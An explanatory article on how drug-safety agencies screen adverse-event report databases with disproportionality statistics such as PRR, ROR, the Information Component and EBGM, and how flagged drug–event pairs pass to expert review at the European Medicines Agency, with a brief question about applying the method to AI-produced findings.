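# How drug-safety agencies flag signals for expert review, and how far the method suits AI-produced findings

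## What is a drug-safety signal, and why can experts not read every report?

Pharmacovigilance is the work of finding, assessing and preventing harms from medicines and vaccines in use. Much of it relies on case reports, each of which describes a suspected side effect in one patient. Doctors, pharmacists, patients and the companies that sell the drugs submit these reports. National authorities collect them and pool them in international databases, the largest of which hold tens of millions.

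No agency has the staff to read every report, so agencies run a statistical screen over the whole collection. The screen scores each drug–event pair (one drug combined with one medical event), and experts study the few pairs that stand out. Regulators use the word "signal" only for information that someone has judged strong enough to warrant further investigation, so a high score alone is not a signal.

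### Why rare harms appear only after approval

Regulators approve new drugs based on randomised trials, which are poor at finding rare harms. Trials are too small to catch very rare reactions, often exclude vulnerable patients, and take place in tightly controlled settings that may not resemble ordinary care (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*).

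A clinical trial can be too small to reveal a rare injury. Suppose a drug injures one user in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one such injury, and one case would prove little, because some patients would have fallen ill anyway. If a million people take the drug, it will injure about a hundred of them.

Such discoveries can come decades after approval. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) lists the safety questions its expert committee considered that year. One was appendicitis in patients on clozapine, an antipsychotic that doctors have prescribed for decades, and it led to a change in the product information. Another concerned elderly people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live chikungunya vaccine, and it led to a formal European review of the vaccine.

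Organised reporting grew out of the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960 caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. The World Health Organization (WHO) began its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968, and *Birth defects reporting and the use of dydrogesterone* traces the programme's database, VigiBase, to the same year and disaster. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation founded in 1978, now runs both. According to the resource profile *VigiBase* (2026), the database receives reports from more than 160 countries, and about 80% of the reports concern medicines and 20% vaccines.

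### What a case report contains and who sends it

The form is much the same everywhere. It records administrative details (year, country, type of reporter), the patient's age and sex, the reaction with its dates and outcome, and the drugs with their dates and the reasons for prescribing them. According to *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*, the reporter also labels each drug "suspected", "interacting", or "concomitant", the last for a drug the patient happened to be taking. Many reports include a free-text account, and some have half their fields empty.

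A report does not establish that the drug caused the event. An *adverse event* is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a patient who has received a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. An *adverse reaction* is an adverse event for which a causal link to the drug is at least a reasonable possibility. Under the European Medicines Agency's definitions, every report that a clinician or patient sends spontaneously counts as a suspected adverse reaction unless the sender specifically rules out a link. Because the label "suspected reaction" is partly applied by default, the sender may have had a strong suspicion or hardly any.

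Before a computer can count events, someone must code them in a common vocabulary. Drug-safety bodies use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), in which a "heart attack" on the form becomes "myocardial infarction". *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* lists MedDRA's five levels in ascending order: lowest level terms, preferred terms, high-level terms, high-level group terms and system organ classes, such as cardiac disorders. The event in a drug–event pair is usually a preferred term. In tests, screening at that level has done well both at finding known reactions and at avoiding false ones, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017).

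Coding still loses information. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) note in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* that coders may record the same event under one term or several, and under more or less specific terms. Reports of a single harm can then be spread over several drug-event pairs, each with a smaller count.

Most reports arrive through companies. In 2025 EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, received 1,765,581 reports on medicines already on the market, of which companies sent 1,526,106 and national authorities 239,475. European patients and consumers were the original source of 113,300, about 6% of the total and 11% fewer than the year before. Nearly two-thirds of all the reports described cases outside the European Economic Area, because companies must also report cases elsewhere involving drugs authorised in Europe. Companies have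 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days for a non-serious one. For everyone else, reporting is largely voluntary.

### How large the databases are

*Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) compares four databases as they stood on 31 December 2025. The table shows their counts alongside the European figure for the same day.

| Database | Coverage | Size at the end of 2025 | Source |
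|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Worldwide, for WHO | about 42.4 million reports | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| EudraVigilance | Medicines authorised in Europe, cases worldwide | 31,253,245 reports on 17,898,709 cases | European Medicines Agency |
| FAERS | US Food and Drug Administration | about 26.3 million reports | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| VAERS | United States, vaccines only | about 2.7 million reports | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
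| JADER | Japan | about 0.9 million reports | Panajotovikj and Mestres |

These rows can't be added up to get a world total, because the databases overlap. About 11.1 million reports are in both VigiBase and FAERS, and EudraVigilance forwarded 658,743 reports to WHO in 2025 alone. The rows also count different things. In EudraVigilance, a case is one patient's episode, and each follow-up with new information adds another report to it, so the 31.2 million reports cover 17.9 million cases. VigiBase combines the original report and any linked follow-ups into one record, as *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* describes, so it is fairer to compare its 42.4 million records with the 17.9 million European cases. Some patients still appear twice, for instance when a hospital and a company report the same episode separately. EMA staff assessed 202,820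 pairs of suspected duplicates in 2025.

The collections also keep growing. VigiBase held about 36 million reports in January 2023, and Barrett and colleagues, in a revision of their paper, put it at 44 million three years later. The table gives a somewhat lower count for the month before that, so "more than 40 million" is precise enough.

Europe's intake for 2025 was about 1.13 million separate cases. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 189,000 hours, a year's work for about 110 people. At the same rate, reading all of VigiBase would take around 7 million hours. The Uppsala centre has about 200 staff for all its work, and they would need about twenty years to do this reading even if they did nothing else.

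A government could, if necessary, pay 110 people to read the reports, but they would still struggle to find signals. A single report that a patient on an antibiotic developed hepatitis is unremarkable, because hepatitis has many causes. It becomes interesting when a reader connects it with similar reports from other countries and months, which colleagues read and set aside, and when someone knows how often hepatitis appears in reports on other drugs. That frequency can be learned only by counting. European guidance therefore recommends summary statistics once a database receives too many reports for staff to scrutinise each one, to focus attention on groups of reports worth reading.

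### What the counts cannot tell

It is tempting to read a large number of reports as a sign of a dangerous drug. Write R for the number of reports on a pair, N for the number of people who took the drug, p for the share of them who suffered the event, and r for the share of those events that someone reported. Then

R = N × p × r.

Doctors and patients want to know p, but the database contains only R. If one drug has 1,000 reports of hepatitis and another has 100, the first may be ten times as risky, it may have ten times as many users, or its users' doctors may be ten times as likely to report a case.

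Reporting systems are not designed to collect N, the number of people exposed to a drug, because with few exceptions nobody files a report about a patient who took a drug and stayed well. When WHO opened public access to VigiBase data, it warned that no one can calculate how frequent a reaction is without N, as FDAnews reported in *WHO Database Keeps Track of Adverse Drug Reactions*. Assessors can sometimes estimate N from other sources, and European guidance tells them to weigh the number of cases against patient exposure when they examine a drug-reaction pair closely.

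Besides being small, r is uneven. Fusaroli and colleagues describe why some events never reach the database. Some need a specialist test to diagnose, and others begin so long after the last dose that nobody suspects the drug. Doctors may not know that a patient takes a herbal remedy. Even when someone does suspect the drug, the chance of a report depends on how severe the event is, how new the drug is, recent press coverage, and whether the person knows the reporting system exists and cares to use it. Swissmedic's *Vigilance News* attributes persistent under-reporting in hospitals to lack of time and complex paperwork.

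If r were small but the same for every drug and event, comparisons between drugs would still be valid. Because r varies, a rise in reports can reflect a change in harm or a change in reporting, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. The screening statistics do not need the missing N because they use only the database. They compare the number of reports on a drug-event pair with its *expected count*, the number there would be if the drug and the event were reported independently of each other. Analysts call an excess over the expected count *disproportionality*. It describes reporting and does not give a rate of harm.

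### Flag, signal and adverse reaction

There are three stages between the reports and a warning in the package leaflet, and the official terms make them easy to confuse. When the disproportionality of a drug-event pair passes a set threshold, the European Medicines Agency calls the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting". A plainer word is *flag*, since a computer can produce one without any medical judgement.

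The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a *signal* as information, from one or more sources, that suggests a new and potentially causal association between a drug and an event, or a new aspect of a known one, and that someone judges likely enough to justify checking. The signal then goes through further stages of review. Even when a reviewer confirms a signal for discussion by the European expert committee, this is not a finding that the drug caused the event. The last stage is an *established adverse reaction*, for which regulators consider the evidence strong enough to add the reaction to the drug's official product information.

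Hepatitis with ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, has gone from flag to signal to established reaction. Fusaroli and colleagues recalculated its record in VigiBase with data to the end of 2024. Across all ages there was no excess, with 297 reports against an expected 350. But there were 58 reports against an expected 34 among patients aged 75 to 86, and 31 against 13 among those over 85. Those two excesses are flags. On their own they have several possible explanations, including that very old patients with serious infections have other reasons for liver trouble. In an earlier study, which tested screening by risk group, researchers had noticed the excess in the elderly and identified hepatitis with ceftriaxone as a signal for that group. The product information now lists hepatitis, so it has become an established reaction. The 2024 figures were calculated after the fact, and the numbers that the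 original researchers saw will have been different.

Most pairs do not get that far. Insulin is flagged for ischaemic stroke, with 167 reports against 114 expected, but people take insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, the count is below expectation, at 81 against 166. A pair can also become a signal and later be "refuted", which in European guidance means that assessors cannot establish a causal link *at that point in time*. This leaves room for later reports to reopen the question.

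Signals can also begin without any flag. Of the pairs that EMA staff reviewed in detail in 2025, 68% came from screening EudraVigilance and 27% from the scientific literature.

### From reading to screening

Researchers developed the idea of disproportionality in the 1970s. Stricker and Tijssen first used it in 1992, and a handful of organisations began routine screening with it in the late 1990s. By then computers had made the calculation easy, and as the databases grew, agencies and companies around the world adopted the practice. Fusaroli and colleagues insist that the statistic should support experts rather than decide for them, and they call it questionable to draw conclusions about cause from it alone.

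In practice, though, the statistic has a large effect on what experts look at. EMA's signal team examined 1,201 pairs in detail in 2025, a year in which nearly 1.8 million reports arrived. The team was unlikely to look closely that year at any pair that neither the screen nor its other sources had brought forward.

Other fields are starting to face a similar imbalance. AI systems can generate claimed results in bulk, such as proofs, software flaws or statistical associations, and few specialists can check them. Drug safety offers a possible model, in which agencies receive too many reports to read, compute a simple score for every drug-event pair, and have experts review only the pairs that the score selects. Whether the model suits AI-produced findings depends first on whether they have equivalents of a report, a drug-event pair and an expected count. It depends just as much on how well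 the screen has worked in drug safety, including how it has handled false alarms and missed harms.

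## How does the statistic decide which drug–event pairs stand out?

Every score in routine use starts from the same four counts. Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 reports, of which 2,000 name a certain drug, 5,000 name a certain event and 30 name both. Sorting the reports by whether they name the drug and whether they name the event gives a two-by-two table.

| | Event named | Event not named | Total |
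|---|---|---|---|
| Drug named | a = 30 | b = 1,970 | 2,000 |
| Drug not named | c = 4,970 | d = 993,030 | 998,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

To judge whether 30 is a lot, an analyst works out the expected count, E. The event appears in 0.5% of all reports. At that same rate, 10 of the drug's 2,000 reports would name it. In general,

E = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the event) ÷ all reports.

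Norén (2005) points out in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data* that the word "expected" is slightly misleading. E is an estimate of how often a drug and an event would appear together if they were independent, though nobody believes that all drugs and events are independent. Patients on heart drugs, for example, have more heart attacks than other people, whatever the drugs do. E serves as a baseline because a computer can calculate it for every pair from three totals.

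### Why the number of users drops out

The count R = N × p × r mixes the risk, p, with the number of users, N, and the share of events reported, r, and the database contains none of the three. Suppose, though, that r is the product of two tendencies: u, how readily people report anything about this drug, and v, how readily they report this kind of event. The event's share of the drug's reports is then

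(N × p × u × v) ÷ (the sum of N × p × u × v over all the drug's events).

N and u are the same in every term, so they cancel, and a drug doesn't score higher just because it is popular or its makers report diligently. Norén likewise explains that comparing a pair with the totals for its drug and its event automatically compensates for differences in how much people report each of them. The comparison can't compensate when people report one particular combination more than usual, for instance after press coverage, because r is then no longer a product of u and v.

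What remains after the cancelling is a comparison between the event and the drug's other events. That is a weaker thing than a risk.

### Two simple ratios

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which dates in its usual form from a 2001 paper by Stephen Evans and colleagues, divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)].

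In the example this is 1.5% ÷ 0.498%, or 3.01. The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds in place of shares:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (a × d) ÷ (b × c),

which gives 3.04. The two differ little as long as the event makes up a small part of the drug's reports. If 1,000 of the 2,000 reports named the event, the PRR would be 125 and the ROR 249.

Dividing the observed count by E gives a third ratio, 30 ÷ 10 = 3. It differs slightly from the PRR because E comes from the whole database, including the drug's own reports. The difference matters for very common drugs. Norén shows that the ratio moves towards 1 as the drug's share of the database grows, however strong the association. A drug that accounts for half of all reports cannot have a ratio above 2.

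Each ratio comes with a 95% interval, a range that allows for the luck of the count. For the ROR it is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)],

and for the PRR

exp[ln(PRR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d))].

In the example, the interval runs from 2.12 to 4.37 for the ROR and from 2.11 to 4.30 for the PRR. Nearly all of the width comes from the term 1/a, where a is the number of reports on this pair, here 30. A database ten times larger would hardly narrow either interval unless it also held more reports on this pair.

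The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists the usual conditions for a flag. One rule requires at least three reports, or five in some versions, and a 95% interval whose lower end is above 1. Another requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from independence, with a correction for small counts. Here chi-square is 38, and the pair meets both rules.

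### One report against a tenth of a report

The simple ratios are unreliable when counts are small. If a drug appears in 100 of the million reports and an event appears in 1,000, the expected number of reports naming both is 0.1. A single such report makes the observed count ten times the expected one, and both the PRR and the ROR are about 10. Ranked by ratio, this pair would be far above the one with 30 reports.

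A single report may be due to chance. Suppose 0.1 reports are expected for a drug–event pair. If the drug and event are unrelated and reports arrive at random, the chance of seeing at least one is 9.5%. Among 100,000 such pairs, about 9,500 would show a ratio of 10 or more by luck. For a single report, the interval on the ROR runs from 1.41 to 72. Its lower end is above 1, so only the rule of at least three reports prevents a flag. The interval is also unreliable here, because its formula relies on an approximation that fails at a count of one.

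Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, also find ordinary significance tests inadequate because they mix up the size of an effect with the amount of data behind it. A pair with 10,300 reports against 10,000 expected would easily reach significance, although the excess is only 3%. The observed-to-expected ratio shows the size of the effect, and a separate correction deals with sparse data.

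### Shrinkage and the Information Component

The correction is *shrinkage*, which pulls a score towards "no association" when few reports support it. The *Information Component* (IC), the measure that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses on VigiBase, has it built in:

IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)],

where O is the observed count. This is the formula given in R Documentation's *Information component*, the manual page of a software package that follows the 2011 paper. The logarithm to base 2 makes the scale easy to read. An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many, 2 four times as many, and −1 half as many.

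Adding 0.5 to both counts amounts to a prior assumption. Let λ be the true ratio of reported to expected counts, which the observed ratio tends to approach as reports accumulate. The method starts with a range of plausible values for λ, described by a gamma distribution with mean 1 and both parameters equal to 0.5. It then treats the observed count O as a random draw with mean λ × E. Together, these give a gamma distribution for λ with parameters O + 0.5 and E + 0.5, whose mean is (O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5). The IC is the base-2 logarithm of that mean.

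The prior carries the weight of half an expected report, so it dominates when E is small and fades when E is large. All of these pairs have a raw ratio of 10:

- 1 report against 0.1 expected has a shrunk ratio of 2.5;
- 10 reports against 1 expected have a shrunk ratio of 7;
- 100 reports against 10 expected have a shrunk ratio of 9.6.

To get the interval, analysts take the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the same gamma distribution and convert them to the log scale. They call the lower one IC025, and the usual rule flags a pair when IC025 is above zero.

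For 30 reports against 10, the IC is log₂(30.5 ÷ 10.5) = 1.54 and the gamma distribution gives a lower limit of 0.98. Many published studies use a shortcut, which *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, sets out:

IC025 ≈ IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−3/2).

The shortcut gives 0.93, and both methods flag the pair. One report against 0.1 expected gives a seemingly high IC of 1.32, but the lower limit is about −2.5 either way.

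According to the manual page, the lower limit cannot exceed zero unless there are more than three reports. But under the page's own formula, three reports are enough if the expected count is below about 0.35, and two are never enough.

The original version was more elaborate. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (Bate, Lindquist and Edwards, 1998) described it when VigiBase held nearly two million reports and an expert panel was struggling to search them. The "neural network" has little in common with today's language models. It estimated the probability that a report would mention the drug, the event or both together, starting from priors that favoured independence. In a test on old data, it detected the known link between cough and captopril, a blood-pressure drug, early. It did not flag rash with digoxin, a heart drug, because the two are common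 in reports and often appear together by coincidence.

### The empirical Bayes geometric mean

The IC uses the same prior for every database. The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) lets the data choose the prior. It grew out of work that the statistician William DuMouchel published in 1999. The method assumes that the true ratios λ, across all pairs in the database, follow a mixture of two gamma distributions:

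λ ~ P × Gamma(α₁, β₁) + (1 − P) × Gamma(α₂, β₂).

One of the two typically describes the great mass of pairs with ratios around or below 1, and the other a minority that spreads out to high values. Software looks for the five numbers P, α₁, β₁, α₂ and β₂ that make the counts in the whole database most probable. It then updates the mixture for each pair with that pair's own O and E, as with the IC, and adjusts the weights of the two parts according to which of them better explains the count. The EBGM is the geometric mean of the updated distribution:

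EBGM = exp(average of ln λ, given O and E).

Analysts usually calculate E within groups of similar reports and add up the results. They flag a pair when EB05, the 5% point of the distribution, is at least 2.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fit gives P = 0.1, with α₁ = 0.2 and β₁ = 0.06 for the minority and α₂ = 1.4 and β₂ = 1.8 for the rest. The actual values differ between databases. With these values, the pair with one report against 0.1 expected has an EBGM of only about 1.3, because under the fitted model it most likely belongs to the rest. The pair with 30 reports has an EBGM of about 2.7, but its EB05 is 1.96, just under the threshold.

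| Measure | 30 reports, 10 expected | 1 report, 0.1 expected | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ÷ expected | 3.0 | 10 | none |
| PRR | 3.01 (chi-square 38) | 10.0 (chi-square 1.6) | PRR at least 2, chi-square at least 4, at least 3 reports |
| ROR | 3.04 (lower limit 2.12) | 10.1 (lower limit 1.41) | lower limit above 1, at least 3 reports |
| IC | 1.54 (lower limit 0.98, or 0.93 by the shortcut) | 1.32 (lower limit −2.5) | lower limit above 0 |
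| EBGM, with the assumed prior | 2.7 (lower limit 1.96) | 1.3 (lower limit 0.3) | lower limit at least 2 |

### Where to set the threshold

The one near miss in the table is due to the EBGM rule's higher threshold. That rule requires a lower limit of 2, while the ROR rule requires 1 and the IC rule requires 0, which is a ratio of 1 expressed on a log scale. If the EBGM threshold were also 1, the pair would pass comfortably.

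This fits the European Medicines Agency's reading of the evidence. Studies comparing the statistics found that they can perform about equally well with suitable thresholds, so the choice of threshold matters far more than the choice of statistic. If thresholds are too low, reviewers get more flags than they can handle, and a larger share of them are false. If they are too high, reviewers detect a real reaction late or never.

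The agency recommends using the lower end of the interval, since it drops further below the estimate when reports are few. In tests, a threshold on the lower end did better alone than combined with a minimum value for the ratio. To reduce false flags, the agency prefers to raise the required number of reports. It warns against setting the threshold for the lower end above 1, because that could miss reactions that raise a risk only modestly. Organisations that require an EB05 of at least 2 accept that they may miss such reactions in return for a shorter list.

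Published studies often use stricter criteria. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* requires a PRR and an ROR of at least 3, along with the usual limits for the IC and EBGM, and labels pairs that pass all four tests "high-confidence". It then looks for the same result in a second database. Such agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all four measures are calculated from the same four counts and so tend to agree on a large excess whatever its cause. The two databases in that study, FAERS and the public version of VigiBase, also share millions of reports.

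No single rule suits every drug or database. The European Medicines Agency notes that flags on older drugs are less likely to be real, which might justify different thresholds for newer and older drugs. It also notes that a rule's performance varies with the range of products in the database, and it advises every organisation to test its rule on its own data.

### Scoring millions of pairs at once

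A 95% interval was designed for one comparison at a time, but a screen makes an enormous number of them. In 2005, when VigiBase was less than a tenth of its present size, it covered about 15,000 drug substances and 2,000 reaction terms, or 30 million possible pairs. About 600,000 of these pairs had at least one report, according to Norén. Half of those had two reports or fewer, and only 15% had more than ten.

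If 600,000 unrelated pairs each had a 2.5% chance of a false flag, the screen would produce 15,000 flags by chance. The IC produces fewer false flags because sparse pairs must meet a much stricter threshold. The next table gives the smallest count that lifts IC025 above zero and the chance that an unrelated pair reaches it.

| Expected count | Reports needed for a flag | Observed ÷ expected at that point | Chance of a flag if there is no association |
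|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 30 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 121 | 1.21 | 2.3% |

Most drug–event pairs have few reports, so chance flags would be most numerous among these pairs, and shrinkage removes most of them. It does not use the number of pairs the screen has scored. Fusaroli and colleagues note that shrinkage lowers the risk of false positives but does not formally control their rate.

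The stricter of two kinds of formal control limits the chance of even one false flag among all the pairs. The simplest way to do this is to divide the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. With 30 million pairs and a 5% limit, a pair would be flagged only if its p-value, the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed arising by chance, were below about 1.7 in a billion. The pair with 30 reports against 10 expected has a p-value of about one in four million, so it would not be flagged, even though its count is three times the expected one.

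The looser kind limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of chance results among the flags. The standard procedure sorts all m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which

p ≤ k × q ÷ m,

where q is the share the analyst will tolerate. It then flags every pair up to that rank. With m at 30 million and q at 5%, the bar for rank 151 is one in four million, so the example pair would get its flag once about 150 other pairs had smaller p-values. A large database full of well-known reactions would probably supply them. This suits screening better, since an agency can live with some wasted reviews as long as it can predict roughly how many there will be.

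The rate is an average over the list, which makes it easy to misread for a single pair. If a list of 1,000 flags has a false discovery rate of 5%, about 50 are there by chance, and most of those will be near the bottom. A reviewer who opens the last flag on the list faces much worse odds than one in twenty. Geneticists, who test thousands of genes at a time, met this problem early. Their usual per-item score, the q-value, is the lowest false discovery rate at which the item would still make the list. *Empirical Bayes estimation of posterior probabilities of enrichment* (2012) finds q-values too low to serve as the probability that a particular result is false. It recommends estimating that probability directly, as the *local* false discovery rate:

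The probability that a drug–event pair with a given score has no association is (share of all pairs with no association × how likely such pairs are to give that score) ÷ how likely any pair is to give that score.

The Bayesian methods in drug safety can produce a similar figure. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, the analysis plan for a study of multiple sclerosis drugs, notes that the model behind the IC can also estimate the probability of no association for each flag. That probability would help a reviewer choose what to examine next more than a yes-or-no flag would.

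Scoring subgroups such as age bands or countries separately multiplies the number of tests again. Fusaroli and colleagues call for a correction in that case, such as a 99% interval. The example pair would still pass, with a lower limit of about 0.8, but weaker real associations would fail.

### Chance is the only error these methods address

Shrinkage, intervals and false-discovery control all address whether a count could have arisen by chance if the drug and event were independent in the reports. When the two are linked for some reason other than harm, these methods correctly rule out chance, but the flag is still a false alarm.

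Insulin has an excess of stroke reports that diabetes explains, yet the pair still passes, with an IC of 0.55 and a lower limit of about 0.3. With ten times as many reports in the same proportions, the lower limit would rise to nearly 0.5, and the flag would look more secure but be just as wrong. A false-discovery method would also count the pair as a true discovery, because its null hypothesis is independence, and the drug and event are not independent in the reports. Subgroup analysis can remove some of this bias, which has many sources besides the patient's illness.

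Many reports on other drugs can also raise the baseline, E, and lower a score that should have been high.

### What the number measures

A PRR of 3 means that the event makes up three times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. It does not mean that the drug's users are three times as likely to experience the event.

Suppose two drugs each have a million users and cause hepatitis at the same rate, and doctors have sent in 100 hepatitis reports for each. The first drug has 2,000 reports in total, while the second has 10,000 because it also causes a lot of nausea. Hepatitis makes up 5% of the first drug's reports and 1% of the second's. If it makes up 0.5% of reports for all other drugs, the PRRs are 10 and 2. The fivefold difference comes entirely from the nausea reports, since the risk of hepatitis is the same.

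The sources disagree a little about how well a score reflects risk, but their positions are compatible. The European Medicines Agency cites research that found a correlation between disproportionality and the relative risks that epidemiologists measure in studies with known exposure. The review of disproportionality methods calls the correlation weak and limits it to known associations. Fusaroli and colleagues reject using the score as a measure of effect, even after adjustment for bias. Over hundreds of known reactions, higher scores may go with higher risks on average, which is enough to make the score useful for sorting. But the scatter is too wide to estimate the risk for a single pair from its score, or to call one drug safer than another because its score is lower.

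The score also does not measure how much a finding matters. It is calculated the same way for a mild rash as for liver failure, and for a reaction that has been in the leaflet for thirty years as for one nobody has noticed. When Bate and colleagues ran their method on one quarterly update of VigiBase, 1,004 suspected pairs passed the 97.5% level. Only 307 of them involved potentially serious reactions, and 53 of those 307 concerned new drugs. Twelve of the 53 were missing from the standard reference works the team checked.

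## What happens between a flag and an expert's decision?

European regulators sort their flags much as Bate and colleagues did, by how serious the event is, how new the drug is and whether the reaction is already known. They do this all year round and follow it with several rounds of human review. The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the expert committee on drug safety at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), carries out the last round.

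### One monitoring report per substance

Reviewers receive the scores in an electronic reaction monitoring report, which gives the statistics for one active substance's drug–event pairs. According to the European Medicines Agency, its staff and national authorities received 14,555 of these reports in 2025, covering 2,799 substances. Of these reports, 7,731 were monthly, 5,169 quarterly and 1,655 six-monthly. Dividing each figure by the number of cycles in a year gives roughly 640 substances on the monthly schedule, 1,290 on the quarterly and 830 on the six-monthly. A little under a quarter of the substances therefore account for more than half of the reports.

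How often a medicine is checked depends on how long it has been on the market, how many patients take it, which risks are still unresolved and how many case reports are arriving. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on signal management recommends a check at least every six months, and more often for most medicines under "additional monitoring", an EU list made up largely of new products.

EMA's signal team reads the monitoring reports on every substance that is in at least one medicine with a single EU-wide licence. National authorities read the rest. For 1,695 substances, one country reads the reports for the others, so about two dozen offices don't have to read the same ones. EU reviewers work substance by substance, whereas the Uppsala Monitoring Centre ranks drug-reaction pairs from its whole database.

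### Events that reviewers read whatever the score

Some events are so often caused by medicines that a single case report deserves attention. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets, is one of them. A statistical rule that requires three reports would flag these events too late. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on statistical methods therefore recommends a list of "designated medical events", which are sent for clinical review regardless of the statistics and given priority.

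Reviewers can use a longer list of "important medical events" to drop flagged drug-event pairs whose events matter less to patients. The shorter list of designated events instead adds pairs that the score may have missed. Nearly all designated events are also on the longer list.

EMA sees no obvious relation between how serious an event is and how likely it is that the drug caused it. Both lists count seriousness because missing a serious reaction would do more harm. For the same reason, the agency suggests highlighting new reports of deaths and counting them separately for each drug-event pair. It also warns that prioritizing every death would raise many false alarms. Patients on cancer drugs, for example, often die of the disease.

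Some further checks look for harms that an overall score can hide or dilute:

- For children, the agency recommends a lower minimum number of reports, because fewer arrive, and a separate list of events that tend to have worse outcomes in the young.
- For children and older patients alike, reviewers should see any pair whose disproportionality is significantly higher inside the group than outside it.
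- Monitoring reports should show how many case reports mention overdose, misuse or medication errors, since those circumstances can change a reviewer's view of the cause.
- A sudden rise in reports on one product can point to a faulty batch or a new pattern of abuse.

The last of these is the least proven. EMA acknowledges that few studies have tested how well such methods work, and the number of reports also jumps when a vaccine season starts, a company begins a patient support scheme or the press runs a story.

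### Reactions already on the label

The best-known reactions score high because they are real, so a screen that ignored what was already known would flag them every month. Reviewers therefore check whether the product information already covers the event. They also look at other medicines with the same substance, the original licence application and the safety reviews that companies submit periodically. If the label names only the class the event belongs to, a reviewer may decide that this is enough.

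A reaction already on the label may still need review, because it can turn out to be more frequent or more severe than doctors thought, or to affect different patients. Such drug-reaction pairs are easy to pass over because they seem to contain nothing new. Doctors have long known, for example, that clozapine can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection, and patients need regular blood tests for that reason. In 2025, PRAC nevertheless took up new information on this risk as a signal, and the review ended with a change to the label and a letter to health professionals.

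A person decides which drug-event pairs to investigate further. Under EMA's guideline, not every flagged pair needs further investigation, and some pairs that the statistics did not flag do need it.

### Detailed review and validation

Once reviewers have picked a drug-event pair, they open the case reports behind it to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify further analysis. This step is called *validation*.

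Reviewers first remove duplicates, then look for cases that support a link. A case is strong if the event began at a plausible time after the first dose, nothing else explains it, and it stopped when the patient stopped the drug. It is stronger still if the event came back when the patient took the drug again. Reviewers also look at whether the cases resemble one another, whether higher doses go with more harm, whether a biological mechanism is plausible, and how many people take the drug. EMA's guideline lists nine such items under strength of evidence, the last of which is disproportionality, "if applicable".

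For the pair with 30 reports against 10 expected, a reviewer might find that six reports are duplicates, nine patients had the event before they took the drug, and eight had another obvious cause. That leaves seven cases. If all seven patients fell ill within two weeks of starting treatment, the pair may well become a signal, but if the cases have nothing in common, the reviewer will probably close it. Comparing the seven with the expected 10 would be a mistake, because nobody has removed similar reports from the data used to calculate the 10. After this point the statistic is of little further use, and the decision depends on the cases.

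Reviewers can reopen a closed pair, like a refuted signal, when new reports arrive. To make that possible, organisations must record each decision with its date and reasons.

### Confirmation and the committee

A validated signal goes into a tracking system that European regulators share. For a medicine with an EU-wide licence, the PRAC member who is its lead assessor, or *rapporteur*, then has 30 days to decide whether the committee should discuss the signal. For other medicines, the lead country decides. Signals approved for discussion are called *confirmed*.

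PRAC then sets priorities. It considers how severe and reversible the reaction is, how many patients face it, and what would happen to them if they stopped treatment, which depends partly on whether another drug could replace it. Some signals need an immediate assessment, while others can wait for the medicine's next periodic review. Regulators can act before the assessment is complete if patients need protection sooner.

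During the assessment, the committee can ask the companies concerned to review all the cases they hold. It can conclude that routine monitoring is enough, recommend a new warning on the label, ask for a study, or start a formal review of the medicine's licence, known as a referral. EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026) reports that work began in October 2026 on a signal concerning human normal immunoglobulin, a treatment made from the antibodies of many blood donors.

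The signals in 2025 ranged from circulatory shock with co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, to eyelash growth with afatinib, a lung cancer drug, and both led PRAC to recommend a label change. Another signal concerned enzalutamide, a prostate cancer drug that can make laboratory tests overstate the amount of digoxin, a heart drug, in a patient's blood. A doctor might then cut the digoxin dose unnecessarily. A search for unusual numbers of reported symptoms could easily miss this problem.

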